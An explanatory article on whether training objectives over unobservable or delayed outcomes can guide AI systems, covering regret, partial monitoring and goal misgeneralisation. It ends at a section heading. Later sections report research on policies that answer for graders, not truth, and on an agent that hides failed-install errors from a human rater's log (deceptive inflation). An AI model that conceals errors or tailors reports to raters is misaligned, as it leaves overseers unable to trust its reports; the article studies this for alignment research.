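# Can objectives over unobservable or unreachable outcomes guide a trained AI system?

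## What makes an outcome unobservable or unreachable

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement, which means scoring the system's actions and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can depend only on what a person or instrument has recorded by the time it is given. But developers often care about outcomes beyond that record, such as whether advice turns out right decades later, or whether work is sound even in parts no reviewer ever checks. Whether objectives over such outcomes can guide a trained system is a question in machine learning theory and in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The question has several versions, because an outcome may be hidden from one party but visible to another, and may be unreachable temporarily or permanently. Some of these situations cause no trouble for training.

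### Training by reinforcement

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step, the thermostat measures the temperature and turns the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule for choosing on or off at a given temperature. At first the policy is close to random, and the room swings between hot and cold. Training makes the choices that led to reward more probable, and after many rounds the policy becomes something like "on below 70, off otherwise". In most modern systems, the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action.

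An *episode* is the stretch of behaviour over which training adds up the reward. It might last a day for the thermostat, but it is usually much shorter for a chatbot. Lambert explains that in the standard setup for training on human judgements, an episode is one prompt and one answer, and the whole answer gets a single score. That score normally comes from a second model that the developers have fitted to people's stated preferences between answers.

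Formally, training looks for the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode of T steps:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹·r_T₋₁ ]

Here each r is the reward at one step, E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With one step a year and γ at 0.95, a reward fifty years away still counts for about 8 per cent of its undiscounted value. But nothing that happens after the last step of the episode is included in the sum, whatever the value of γ.

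The policy also doesn't need the reward as an input. A thermostat's policy can take in only the temperature and still learn from the reward, because the training procedure uses the reward to change the policy's parameters.

### Objective, feedback and learned goal

Suppose a forestry agency commissions a system that advises landowners on planting trees. A landowner enters a plot's soil, slope and rainfall, and the system recommends species, spacing and a thinning plan. The agency's *objective*, meaning what it wants the system to bring about, is a healthy forest on the plot in fifty years.

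The agency can't wait fifty years to finish training, so it asks experienced foresters to rate the advice, or sends a crew after two years to count the seedlings still alive. Those ratings and counts are the *feedback*, the signal actually used in training.

The finished system's *learned goal* is what its advice actually favours, which may match neither the objective nor the feedback. The advice might favour forests that last, fast-growing species that look good at two years and fail at thirty, or whatever phrasing foresters like to read. "Goal" here describes a pattern in behaviour, whether or not the system wants anything.

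The feedback can differ from the objective because the seedling count is a *proxy*, an observable quantity that stands in for the forest. Proxies are normal in AI training. Lambert describes the reward in training on human preferences as at best a proxy for what people want. The learned goal can also differ from the feedback, even when the feedback is perfect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin. During training, reaching the end of the level was closely correlated with getting the coin, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. The paper calls a badly chosen reward *goal misspecification* and a wrong goal learned from limited training data *goal misgeneralisation*.

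According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the coin mistake requires a proxy goal and an intended goal that reward similar behaviour in the training environments but different behaviour in some new one. If sturdy oaks and short-lived poplars did equally well on every count the crew made, the counts give no reason to favour the oaks. Other features of the training may favour one goal over the other, but the reward function alone doesn't show which. Researchers therefore measure *generalisation*, how learned behaviour carries over to cases outside training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an attempt to predict, from the training pipeline, what an agent would pursue in new environments. It covers agents from over 100 different pipelines, each agent tested in more than 250 environments unlike those it had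 trained in.

### Hidden from whom?

An outcome is unobservable only relative to a particular decision-maker. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a variable as observable for a given decision if the decision-maker has immediate access to it at that point, and as latent otherwise. Its historical example is Neptune. Astronomers had worked out the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it stayed latent for all of them until September 1846, when Johann Galle found it with a telescope and corrected the calculated position by one degree. A latent variable can therefore be fairly well known by inference, and a better instrument can make it observable.

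The mild case is an outcome hidden only from the system, at the moment when it acts. Roboticists deliberately train policies with information that the policies won't have when they act. In an actor–critic method, the "actor" is the policy, and the "critic" is a separate component that estimates how much reward will follow from an action. Those estimates guide changes to the policy. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) studies the version in which the critic receives the full state of the environment during training while the actor receives only partial observations. It proves that, for critics of a simple linear form, the extra information removes an error that otherwise arises when the actor's memory treats different situations as the same. The robot policies in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*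 (2025) similarly learned from critics with access to sensor readings that the policies never received.

A reward that the system never sees still trains it, provided the trainer sees it. The planting advisor never sees a seedling, but the crew's count still shapes its advice. Hiding the outcome does make the advice less precise. The advisor can fit its advice to the soil and slope that the landowner entered, but not to a frost pocket that nobody put in the form.

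The problem is harder when the reward is missing from the training procedure itself. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves the room. The task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present, but the learner no longer observes any reward. A learner can often work around this gap. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a corridor with a small coin at the near end, a large coin at the far end, and a button that reveals the coins' values but carries a penalty for pressing it. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pressing the button, which means collecting a reward that the agent does not observe. But a learner that has never pressed the button cannot find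 out which coin is worth more.

This problem differs from that of rare rewards. Parisi and colleagues show the difference by adding a visible penalty to every empty cell that grows with distance from the large coin. Almost every step then produces an informative reward, but a learner that assumes the best about whatever it hasn't tested still takes the small coin, because the one comparison that matters remains hidden.

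The people who give the feedback can't observe everything either. Friedl and colleagues imagine a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Neither the system nor its developers have a measurement of sunshine, so the developers can't check an answer about sunshine, and the training signal can depend on sunshine only indirectly, for example through temperature, which sunshine affects. The system may also observe something that people can't. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a failed command that is missing from the log a human rater reads. Sometimes both have the same data, but only one can use it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams its laser range readings to an operator who can't interpret them.

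Very few outcomes are unobservable in the strict sense that nobody could ever detect them. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) contrasts two cases. In the first, Alice donates to the Against Malaria Foundation and usually doesn't see the people she helps, but someone could go and look. In the second, she cares about a being whose condition has no effect on anything anyone could ever observe, so the outcome is strictly unobservable. Most of the outcomes that worry developers are *partly observed*, meaning that some test or evaluator could reveal them, though not always and not completely.

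However, a reward that an outsider could in principle check is no more useful to a learner than an uncheckable one if the check never enters training. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem unsolvable when no single policy is best under all the reward functions that the learner cannot tell apart. According to Kazemipour and colleagues, one permanently hidden reward is enough to remove the guarantee that learning will reach the best policy.

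### Out of reach, and for how long?

An outcome can be unreachable even if it is observable. If a planet orbiting another star has forests, future telescopes might detect signs of them. But no advice about planting on Earth will affect whether those forests grow or die, during training or afterwards, so every policy the agency could train does equally well on an objective about them.

Advice does affect the forest in fifty years, but too late for training to use the result. If landowners act on the system's advice during training, the trees will be a few feet tall when training ends. If the agency trains the system on paper exercises that nobody carries out, its advice affects no forest until after release, when it affects thousands of acres. The agency might well use a growth simulator, which could run through the fifty years in a second, but the reward would then reflect the simulated forest,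 a proxy only as good as the simulator.

A system could affect some other outcomes during training but never does, because the situations in which it would do so never come up. Training before deployment may not cover every state, which Kazemipour and colleagues mention as one of the ordinary reasons for missing rewards. Perhaps no landowner in the training set had a plot on deep peat. Or the system may have only written advice in training, and the agency later connects it to an account it can use to order seedlings and hire crews. The policy then has options it never had a chance to try, so none of them has ever led to a reward.

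A system's actions can affect what happens after it is shut down, when it can no longer observe the results. In Kosoy's essay, for example, a bodyguard robot stops bullets with its body and is destroyed saving the person it protects. The robot never observes the rescue, but the people around it see all of it.

Visibility and reach vary independently, so an outcome needs a place on both:

| Outcome | Can the system observe it when it acts? | Can the people giving feedback? | Can anyone, ever? | Do the system's (or donor's) actions affect it? |
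|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forest standing in fifty years | No | Not during training | Yes, in fifty years | Yes, but after training ends |
| The person whom a distant donor helped | Usually not | Yes, if someone goes to look | Yes | Yes |
| The failed command missing from the log | Yes | No, they see only the log | Yes, with the full output | Yes, during training |
| Forests on another star's planet | No | No | Perhaps, by telescope | Never |
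| Events after the system is switched off | No | Yes, if they keep watching and wait to score | Yes | Yes, through what it did before |

In the donor and switched-off system cases, the trainer only has to check the outcome and score late enough. In the failed command case, the rater needs a better view. Neither remedy is available in time for the planting advisor, which makes it the harder case. Its objective is clear and its advice will affect a real outcome, but the feedback stops about forty-eight years before that outcome occurs.

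### Where people disagree

There are four main views of what becomes of such an objective.

- An objective that no feedback reflects gives training no guidance, so any good the system does for the old forest is luck or a side effect of something else.
- Training fills the gap with a visible proxy, and the advisor ends up serving the seedling count or the foresters' approval.
- A learned goal can extend further than the feedback that produced it, so that a system trained on two-year results may come to favour forests that last.
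- Developers should rebuild the objective around what some test could reveal, rather than hope that training will find its way to the rest.

The disagreement comes down to four questions, and theorems or experiments bear on each.

- What does training do to a policy when the reward carries no information about the objective, or when the policy never earns any reward?
- Can outcomes that fall after the end of an episode shape a policy at all?
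- Does training on cases that people can check carry over to cases that they can't?
- What does a system do when an outcome that training never touched comes within its reach?

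## The view that an objective no feedback reflects gives no guidance

On this view, if the feedback looks the same whether a policy serves the objective or fails it, training cannot favor the policy that serves it. Learning theory makes this seemingly obvious claim more useful by working out exactly when it holds and how much the learner can lose. The claim holds even for some objectives on which a developer could collect any amount of honest feedback.

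The usual measure is *regret*, which is how much less reward a learner collects than an agent that knew the best policy from the start. Every learner that starts without this knowledge has some regret, because it has to try things out. But if its regret per step shrinks as it gains experience, it is closing in on the best policy. Otherwise, its experience isn't giving it the information it needs.

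### Two worlds that look identical

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, gives a small example in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. An agent has two actions, "plus" and "minus". The world has a starting state worth a reward of 1/2, a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. There are two hypotheses. In the first, plus always leads to the good state and minus to the bad one, and in the second these are swapped. The agent receives the same observation at every step, whatever it does.

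The agent knows the reward function exactly, and it can't do permanent damage, because one correct action takes it from any state to the good one. It lacks only the knowledge of which action does what, and observing a single reward would supply that.

Suppose the two hypotheses are equally likely. The first reward is 1/2 in any case. After that, the agent gets 1 if its last action was the right one for its world and 0 if it wasn't. Since the observations are the same in both worlds, the agent's choices can't depend on which world it is in. If it picks plus with probability q at some step, the next reward is q on average under the first hypothesis and 1 − q under the second. The average of the two is 1/2, whatever q is. With a discount factor γ, every policy therefore expects

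½ + ½γ + ½γ² + … = ½ · 1/(1 − γ)

An agent that knew the true hypothesis would choose correctly every time and collect

½ + γ + γ² + … = ½ + γ/(1 − γ)

The difference, or regret, is ½ · γ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.95, every policy has an expected return of 10, while the informed agent gets 19.5. With γ at 0.99, which gives the distant future more weight, the figures are 50 and 99.5. The longer the uninformed agent lives, the further it falls behind, by half a unit of reward per step on average.

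The planting advisor could end up in the same position with two sources of oak seed whose seedlings look identical at two years, though only one of them resists a disease that strikes at thirty. It could train on a million plots and have no better idea at the end which seed to recommend. (This sets aside the separate argument that a reward due after the episode couldn't shape the policy anyway.)

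### Rewards that nobody sees and rewards that nobody could test

Kosoy attributes the problem in her example to the fact that no experiment could give any information about whether the reward at a given step was 0 or 1. The good and bad states have different rewards, but the agent could never observe any difference between them. This is a stronger condition than an outcome being unseen, since someone could still check on the people whom the distant donor helps. Kosoy's remedy is to allow only rewards that some experiment could estimate.

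An alternative is to replace the hidden reward with its expected value given everything the agent has seen so far. The agent can compute that number at each step, so the reward is no longer hidden. Kosoy shows that the replacement leaves the expected total reward of every policy unchanged. In the example, the expected value is ½ at every step, and the total is still ½ · 1/(1 − γ). The replacement may require more computation, because the new reward function is more complicated.

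However, the replacement changes the regret. The informed agent, which sets the standard, now also earns the expected reward, computed as if it didn't know which world it is in. That reward is 1/2 whatever the agent does. With γ at 0.95, its total falls from 19.5 to 10, and the regret of every policy falls to zero, even that of a policy that flips a coin at each step. A developer who makes this replacement still gets an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs, but loses the one number they could have used to detect that those beliefs never improved.

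### Games with hidden losses

Kosoy's example is extreme, because its actions reveal nothing. *Partial monitoring* is a branch of learning theory that also covers cases where actions reveal something, but perhaps not what the learner needs. A partial monitoring game consists of two tables, each with a row for every action and a column for every possible outcome. The *loss table* gives each action's loss under each outcome, and the *signal table* gives the signal the learner sees. The learner knows both tables. In each round, the environment picks an outcome and the learner picks an action. The learner then sees the signal, but neither the outcome nor the loss. Its regret after n rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight.

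Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, use a simplified spam filter as their example. The filter can mark an email as spam, mark it as not spam, or answer "don't know". A wrong mark costs 1 and a right one costs nothing. "Don't know" costs a fixed amount c, and it is the only action that reveals what the email was. Writing A and B for the two possible signals, the tables are:

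| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Signal if spam | Signal if not spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark as spam | 0 | 1 | A | A |
| Mark as not spam | 1 | 0 | A | A |
| Don't know | c | c | A | B |

This one filter produces four quite different learning problems, depending on the price of asking.

If c is 0, answering "don't know" carries no penalty, and no other answer does better. A filter that always answers "don't know" has zero regret without learning anything.

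Suppose instead that c is above 0 but no more than 1/2, say 0.3. Then the filter needs many questions only when each one wastes little. When about half the emails are spam, either mark has an average loss of about 0.5, so asking is the best action anyway. When 71 per cent are spam, marking everything as spam has an average loss of 0.29, and asking has a loss of 0.30. Telling which is better would take a great many questions, but each wastes only 0.01. When 95 per cent are spam, each question wastes much more, but a few are enough.

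Above 1/2, asking is never the best action, so every question adds some loss. The filter still has to ask, because it learns nothing from marking emails. As a rough calculation, asking m questions adds a loss of about m and lets the filter estimate the share of spam to within about 1/√m. An error of that size, repeated over n emails, adds a loss of about n/√m. The two losses balance when m is about n^(2/3). For a million emails, that means 10,000 questions and an error of about one in a hundred.

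Finally, without the "don't know" option, every signal is an A. If the emails are either all spam or all legitimate, with even odds, the filter gets half of them wrong in expectation, while the best single action gets none wrong. This is Kosoy's example with emails in place of states.

### The classification theorem

According to the *classification theorem*, every game with finitely many actions and outcomes belongs to one of these four classes. The theorem concerns *minimax regret*, the smallest worst-case regret that any learner can achieve. The classes differ in whether the learner can compare the actions that might be best.

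Two actions are *neighbours* if they tie for best under some mix of outcomes, and a small shift in that mix either way makes one or the other the sole best action. With c above 1/2, for instance, the two marks are neighbours, and they tie when exactly half the emails are spam. A game is *globally observable* if, for every pair of neighbours, the learner could work out the difference in their losses by combining signals from any of the actions, including bad ones. It is *locally observable* if the learner could do this using only signals from the two neighbours and any other actions that are also best whenever the two tie. The learner needs only the difference, and Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that in some easy games it can't estimate each action's loss separately.

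| Class | Condition | Version of the spam filter | How regret grows over n rounds | At n = 1,000,000 | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | No neighbours: one action is best whatever happens | c = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable, with neighbours | c above 0 and up to 1/2 | n^(1/2) | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | c above 1/2 | n^(2/3) | 10,000 | 0.01 |
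| Hopeless | Not globally observable | No "don't know" option | n | 1,000,000 | 1 |

These figures leave out constants, which differ from game to game, and logarithmic factors for easy games. In the hopeless spam filter with even odds, for example, the expected regret is n/2, or 500,000. The growth rates are more informative than the totals. Regret per round halves with four times as many rounds in an easy game and with eight times as many in a hard game. In a hopeless game, regret grows in proportion to n, so regret per round never falls towards zero and the learner does not approach the performance of the best action (Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári, 2012, *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring*).

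This result came from several papers. According to Bartók and colleagues, Piccolboni and Schindelhauer identified the hopeless games in 2001 and proved that regret in all the others grows no faster than n^(3/4). Later work lowered that bound to n^(2/3) and separated the easy games from the hard ones. Lattimore and Szepesvári dealt with the last remaining cases, which involve actions that are never the single best choice but can still provide useful information.

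The lower bound on hopeless games matters most for the no-guidance view because it applies to every rule for choosing the next action from past actions and signals, however much computation it takes. Neither a bigger network nor more training data of the same kind can avoid it. The bound holds even though the theorem makes the learner's task easier by assuming it knows both tables. The forestry agency doesn't have the tables, so it would have to guess how seedling counts relate to old forests, and could guess wrong.

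### Hopeless objectives with plenty of feedback

A game can be hopeless even when its signals are informative. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (Zhang and Tewari, 2023) studies a system that ranks the same set of items every round. People judge the relevance of only the first few items, because judging all of them would take too long. In the most restricted case, the system learns only whether its top item was relevant.

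Whether that is enough depends on how the developer scores a ranking. One common score, discounted cumulative gain, gives credit for every relevant item, with more credit for items nearer the top. With feedback on the top item alone, regret on this score grows as n^(2/3), so the system can learn. The normalised version divides this score by the best score any ranking could have achieved in that round. With the same feedback, regret on the normalised score grows in proportion to n. Zhang and Tewari attribute both results to earlier work by Chaudhuri and Tewari.

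By putting each item at the top now and then, the system can learn how often each one is relevant, which is all the plain score requires. But the normalised score also depends on which items tend to be relevant together, and the system can't learn this from judgements of one item at a time. So normalising the score, which seems like a minor change, could leave a developer with a million accurate judgements and an objective they can't guide the system towards. This is good evidence that whether an objective gives guidance depends on the objective and the feedback together, and that the amount of feedback is a poor indicator of it.

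### Luck, priors and partial information

The lower bounds concern the worst case, so they rule out guarantees of success but not success itself. In Kosoy's example with γ at 0.95, an agent that always picks plus collects the full 19.5 if the first hypothesis is true and only 0.5 if the second is. The average is 10, as it has to be. If the first hypothesis is true, the agent does as well as one that knows everything, but it can't learn this from anything it observes.

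An informed guess does better than a random one. Suppose there are good grounds for giving the first hypothesis a 90 per cent chance. Always picking plus then has an expected total of 17.6, and the regret drops from 9.5 to 1.9. The objective is guiding the agent's choice, because an agent with the opposite objective would pick minus. But the 90 per cent estimate came from outside the feedback, and no amount of experience would correct it if it were wrong.

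Kosoy acknowledges that a designer can still allow unobservable rewards by asking only that the agent maximise expected reward under its prior beliefs. The designer then has to give up learnability, meaning any assurance that the agent will come to do well in the environment it actually faces. Kosoy also notes that exact maximisation of this kind is computationally intractable.

Prior knowledge can also rule some worlds out altogether. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) gives an example with two actions and a signal that never varies. The first action gives a reward of 1 under either outcome, and the second gives 0. If the unknown quantity is a probability distribution over the two outcomes, the first action is always best, and a sensible learner has no regret. If the designer instead allows the unknown to be any point in a ball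 around zero, some of those points have negative entries that make the second action better, and every learner has regret proportional to the number of rounds in at least one case. The signal is equally uninformative in both versions, so the difference in regret comes from which worlds the designer allows.

The spam filter works the same way. If we know that most email is spam, marking everything as spam is the best single action even in the hopeless version, and the game becomes trivial. In the hard version, a weaker assumption helps. If the share of spam never falls between 40 and 60 per cent, several hundred questions will almost certainly settle which mark is better. Bartók and colleagues prove a general result of this sort. With suitable limits on what the environment can do, their algorithm reduces the regret in hard games to the easy rate, without needing to be told that the limits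 apply. They consider only globally observable games, though. In a hopeless game, the assumption alone must determine the best action, because no signals can settle what it leaves open.

"Hopeless" is also a harsher word than the mathematics warrants, because it describes how regret grows but not how large it is. If the loss from a wrong mark in the hopeless spam filter were 0.001 instead of 1, the expected regret after a million emails would be 500, less than the 1,000 in the table for an easy game. And one pair of neighbours that the learner can't compare makes a whole game hopeless, even if the signals let it compare every other pair. The agency can still learn something from the seedling count about the forest in fifty years, since a tree that dies in its first winter won't be part of it. Training can steer the advisor away from species that fail early, but it can't help the advisor choose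 between the two seed sources whose trees look alike until they are thirty.

The division into four classes is less secure for games that don't fit in a small table. Kirschner and colleagues extend it to games with finitely many actions in which rewards and signals depend linearly on an unknown quantity, but they describe the classification of games with a continuous range of actions as an open question. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2023) analyses a much broader class of decision problems with hidden rewards. It proves that no reasonable measure of complexity can close the gap between its upper and lower bounds on the amount of data required. The exact rates are therefore not much use for a system that writes free text or controls a robot. The argument for hopelessness applies better to such systems, because it needs only two possible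 worlds that produce the same feedback but have different best actions.

The no-guidance view has a more important limit. The theorems describe the best that any learner could guarantee, not what ordinary training does to a network whose reward doesn't depend on the objective, and they don't show that the resulting policy will be random with respect to that objective. An advisor built on a model already trained on many forestry manuals may well favour disease-resistant oaks. If it does, that preference didn't come from the two-year counts, and the counts wouldn't have revealed the error if the manuals had been wrong.

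### More flexible models

These theorems mostly concern small tables or linear models, and modern networks might do better because they can pick up much subtler patterns. *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) comes close to testing this. It studies partial monitoring in which the learner sees some context before each choice, such as the text of an email, and can use almost any kind of prediction model to estimate the likely outcome from it. Its algorithms achieve the familiar rates, n^(1/2) for locally observable games and n^(2/3) for globally observable ones, and remain practical to compute.

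One of their experiments concerns a service with a cheap language model and an expensive one. For each question, the service can give the user the cheap model's answer and never learn whether it was right, or it can consult the expensive model, whose answer the experiment treats as correct. Consulting the expensive model carries a penalty of 1, and a wrong answer carries a penalty between 1.8 and 3.3, depending on the run. On 12,648 yes-or-no questions, both versions of the new method had a lower average total penalty than an earlier method with a linear model. The service learned to predict errors that it usually didn't see, because consulting the expensive model revealed some of them.

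None of this helps with hopeless games. The older lower bounds still apply, because a game without context is a game in which the context never changes. Balagopalan and colleagues assume global observability and assume that the learner's set of candidate models includes the true one. They set hopeless games aside as uninteresting for the design of algorithms. A flexible model can learn to predict signals very accurately, but they note that if two accounts of the world predict the same signals, the learner may have no way to identify the true one.

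Balagopalan and colleagues' analysis uses the same loss and signal tables in every context, and they list tables that vary with the context as a question for future work. In many real tasks, the tables do vary. The forestry agency might have fifty-year records for a few old plantations and nothing comparable for the rest, so feedback would be informative about the objective on only some plots. The bounds for hopeless games don't determine what a learner could carry over from those plots to the others.

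## The view that training installs a visible proxy instead

If two sources of oak seed look identical to the crew at two years, training on the seedling count favours neither. But most advice differs in ways that affect the count or the foresters' ratings. Poplars fill a plot sooner than oaks, and foresters may rate a confident plan above one full of caveats. On the proxy view, training therefore pushes the advisor towards whatever raises the score, which helps or harms the forest in fifty years depending on how the score relates to the forest's condition then.

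This view is more specific than an appeal to luck, because it predicts that an advisor trained on a proxy will give up some of the old forest whenever that raises the score, and will do so more reliably as it gets better at its job.

### Answers that only have to look right

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that training can install a visible proxy even when the system knows the truth. He calls information *accessible* if developers can check it at least once during training, or if a system trained on checkable questions supplies it without further training. Everything else is *inaccessible*. For example, the figure on a bank statement is accessible, but how much money the customer really has may not be. Christiano was unsure how to classify long-range predictions. Nobody can check them during training, so they are accessible only if a system that learns to predict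 tomorrow can also predict next year.

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) explains the argument with an imaginary world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. Astronomers there train a network that predicts the positions of the planets very accurately. They would also like it to explain why the planets move as they do, but they don't know the laws, so they can't check an explanation against the truth. They can reward explanations that are short and plausible, and they get a network that is good at producing such explanations.

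The general argument starts from the premise that a training score can depend only on things developers have access to, and it compares two policies. The honest policy reports what the system's own model of the world implies. The other, which Christiano calls *instrumental*, gives whichever answer will score best. Both give the true answer to questions that developers can check properly. On other questions, only the honest policy loses points when the truth looks wrong to the graders. If the system can predict the grading well, the instrumental policy never scores lower than the honest one.

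That leaves open which of the two policies training would find. Christiano suspects that the instrumental policy may be simpler. A system that already predicts people well needs only to replace each question with "what answer would score best?", while an honest system needs extra machinery to put its internal model into words. But the instrumental policy takes more computation per answer, because it must work out what is true and then decide what to say. A weak system wouldn't understand the grading well enough to use it. Christiano called the argument informal and expected that it might have gaps.

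*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* argues that engineers should design AI systems they understand, as they do with aeroplanes, instead of searching for a policy that scores well when judged from the outside. Christiano replied that search currently outperforms design by a wide margin in AI, and that he would rather prepare for the case where this continues. A commenter who works on hand-designed learning algorithms added that they have the same problem, because what they learn is still hard to interpret.

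Another commenter questioned the premise. Ancient astronomers predicted positions in the sky without Newton's laws, so a network might do so too, and then it would have no hidden truth to report. This matters for the planting advisor. Suppose the agency asks for a fifty-year forecast with each plan, and foresters grade the forecasts on plausibility. If the advisor has worked out something about old forests that foresters don't believe, the grades teach it to keep quiet. If it knows only what foresters know, the honest and instrumental policies give the same forecast, and any error in it is ordinary ignorance. Christiano's argument is therefore most worrying for systems that know more than their graders. (Getting such a system to report what it knows is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*.)

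### Raters who see only part of the work

Lang and colleagues prove a related result for training on human comparisons that doesn't depend on which policy is simpler. In their model, the policy sees everything that happens, but the rater sees only observations, such as a log. The rater knows what they want and estimates each episode's total reward from their belief about what probably happened. When comparing two episodes, they tend to prefer the one with the higher estimate, and a larger gap makes that choice more likely.

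G is an episode's true total reward, and G_obs is the rater's estimate of it. A policy π's true value J(π) is the average of G over the episodes it produces, and its apparent value J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs over the same episodes. Standard training is based on the assumption that the rater saw everything, so it treats G_obs as G. If comparisons are unlimited and the state fully determines the observations, it selects a policy with the highest J_obs.

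The *overestimation error* of an episode is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Writing E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) for their averages under a policy,

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

So a policy can look better by doing better work, by making the rater overestimate it more, or by making the rater underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues name two bad ways of doing this, each defined by comparison with a reference policy:

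- *Deceptive inflation* means that a policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent value than the reference.
- *Overjustification* means that a policy has a lower underestimation error but also a lower true value than the reference.

Neither definition requires any intention to deceive. Overjustification leaves the rater better informed, but it can take time away from more useful work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

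Their main theorem compares the best policy with the best-looking one. If the best-looking policy has a higher apparent value (J_obs) and a lower true value (J) than the best policy, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best policy. This follows from the equation above, because a higher J_obs and a lower J require a larger E⁺ − E⁻. The best-looking policy must therefore have a higher E⁺, which together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, or a lower E⁻, which together with the lower J is overjustification.

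Their first example is an agent that installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. Installing the drivers is worth 1, installing CUDA is worth 10, and a failed attempt at CUDA is worth −5. The agent can also add a few characters to the command to discard any error message, and a failure hidden this way is worth −6. If only the drivers appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there or tried CUDA, failed and hid the error.

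Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the rater thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, so the rater values a silent log at their average, −2. A visible failure is worth −4. If the agent logs its errors, its true average and its apparent average to the rater are both 3.5 (half of 11 plus half of −4). If it hides them, its true average falls to 3, but its apparent average rises to 4.5 because each failure now looks like −2, so training selects the policy that hides errors.

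The rater in this example already suspects a hidden failure half the time. Training stops favouring the trick only if the rater judges a silent log to be worse than an open failure. The rater must therefore put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding. If r is 1, the rater has to be more than 83 per cent sure.

But a suspicious rater can cause a different failure. If CUDA works only one time in ten, the agent should stop after installing the drivers and collect 1. A rater who is 90 per cent sure that silence hides a failure values stopping at −4.4. An attempt with full logging is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly because nothing is hidden. Training therefore selects the attempt, even though it will probably fail. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads training to the best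 policy, because a hidden attempt either produces a visible success or leaves the same log as stopping, and so always looks better on average than stopping.

In the second example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a mathematics library. This time only a failure produces a message, unless the agent asks for a long log that the rater would rather not read. Compared with stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth 5, a success with the long log is worth 4, and a failure is worth -1. If success and failure are equally likely, installing quietly is the best policy, with an average value of 2. But it never looks best to any rater, because it looks the same as stopping when it succeeds and worse when it fails. Training therefore produces an agent that doesn't install NumPy if the rater is trusting, or one that shows the long log if the rater is sceptical.

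| Task and chance of success | What the rater believes about a silent log | Best policy and its true value | Policy that training selects | True value | Apparent value | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Install and log errors, 3.5 | Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | Deceptive inflation |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Stop after the drivers, 1 | Install and log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | Overjustification |
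| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Install quietly, 2 | Stop after Python | 0 | 4.5 | Both |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Install quietly, 2 | Install with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | Overjustification |

(The NumPy values are relative to stopping after Python.)

Lang and colleagues also ran these four cases, training reward models on the choices of simulated raters. All ten runs of each case ended in the policy the theory predicts. When they varied the rater's beliefs and the penalties, the CUDA agent switched policies exactly where the algebra predicted, and the NumPy agent did so with four exceptions. This is good evidence that the algebra is right. It is weak evidence of how often real raters hold beliefs on the wrong side of a threshold, because the simulated raters were formulas and each task had only a handful of states. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real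 people don't compute expected rewards over everything that might have happened, but they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

A rater who knew exactly what policy the agent was following, and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, would give correct feedback on average without seeing any log. No real rater meets these conditions. The errors in a rater's feedback depend on the gap between how the agent behaves and how the rater thinks it behaves, and training changes the agent's behaviour. Developers could try to model the rater's beliefs and correct for them, but ordinary training doesn't include this step. Methods that adjust the policy directly from preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem.

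For the planting advisor, deceptive inflation might mean recommending large nursery saplings that are almost certain to be alive at two years but have cramped roots that kill them at twenty. Overjustification might mean paying for stakes and labels on every tree so that the crew doesn't miss any.

### Which motivations the feedback selects

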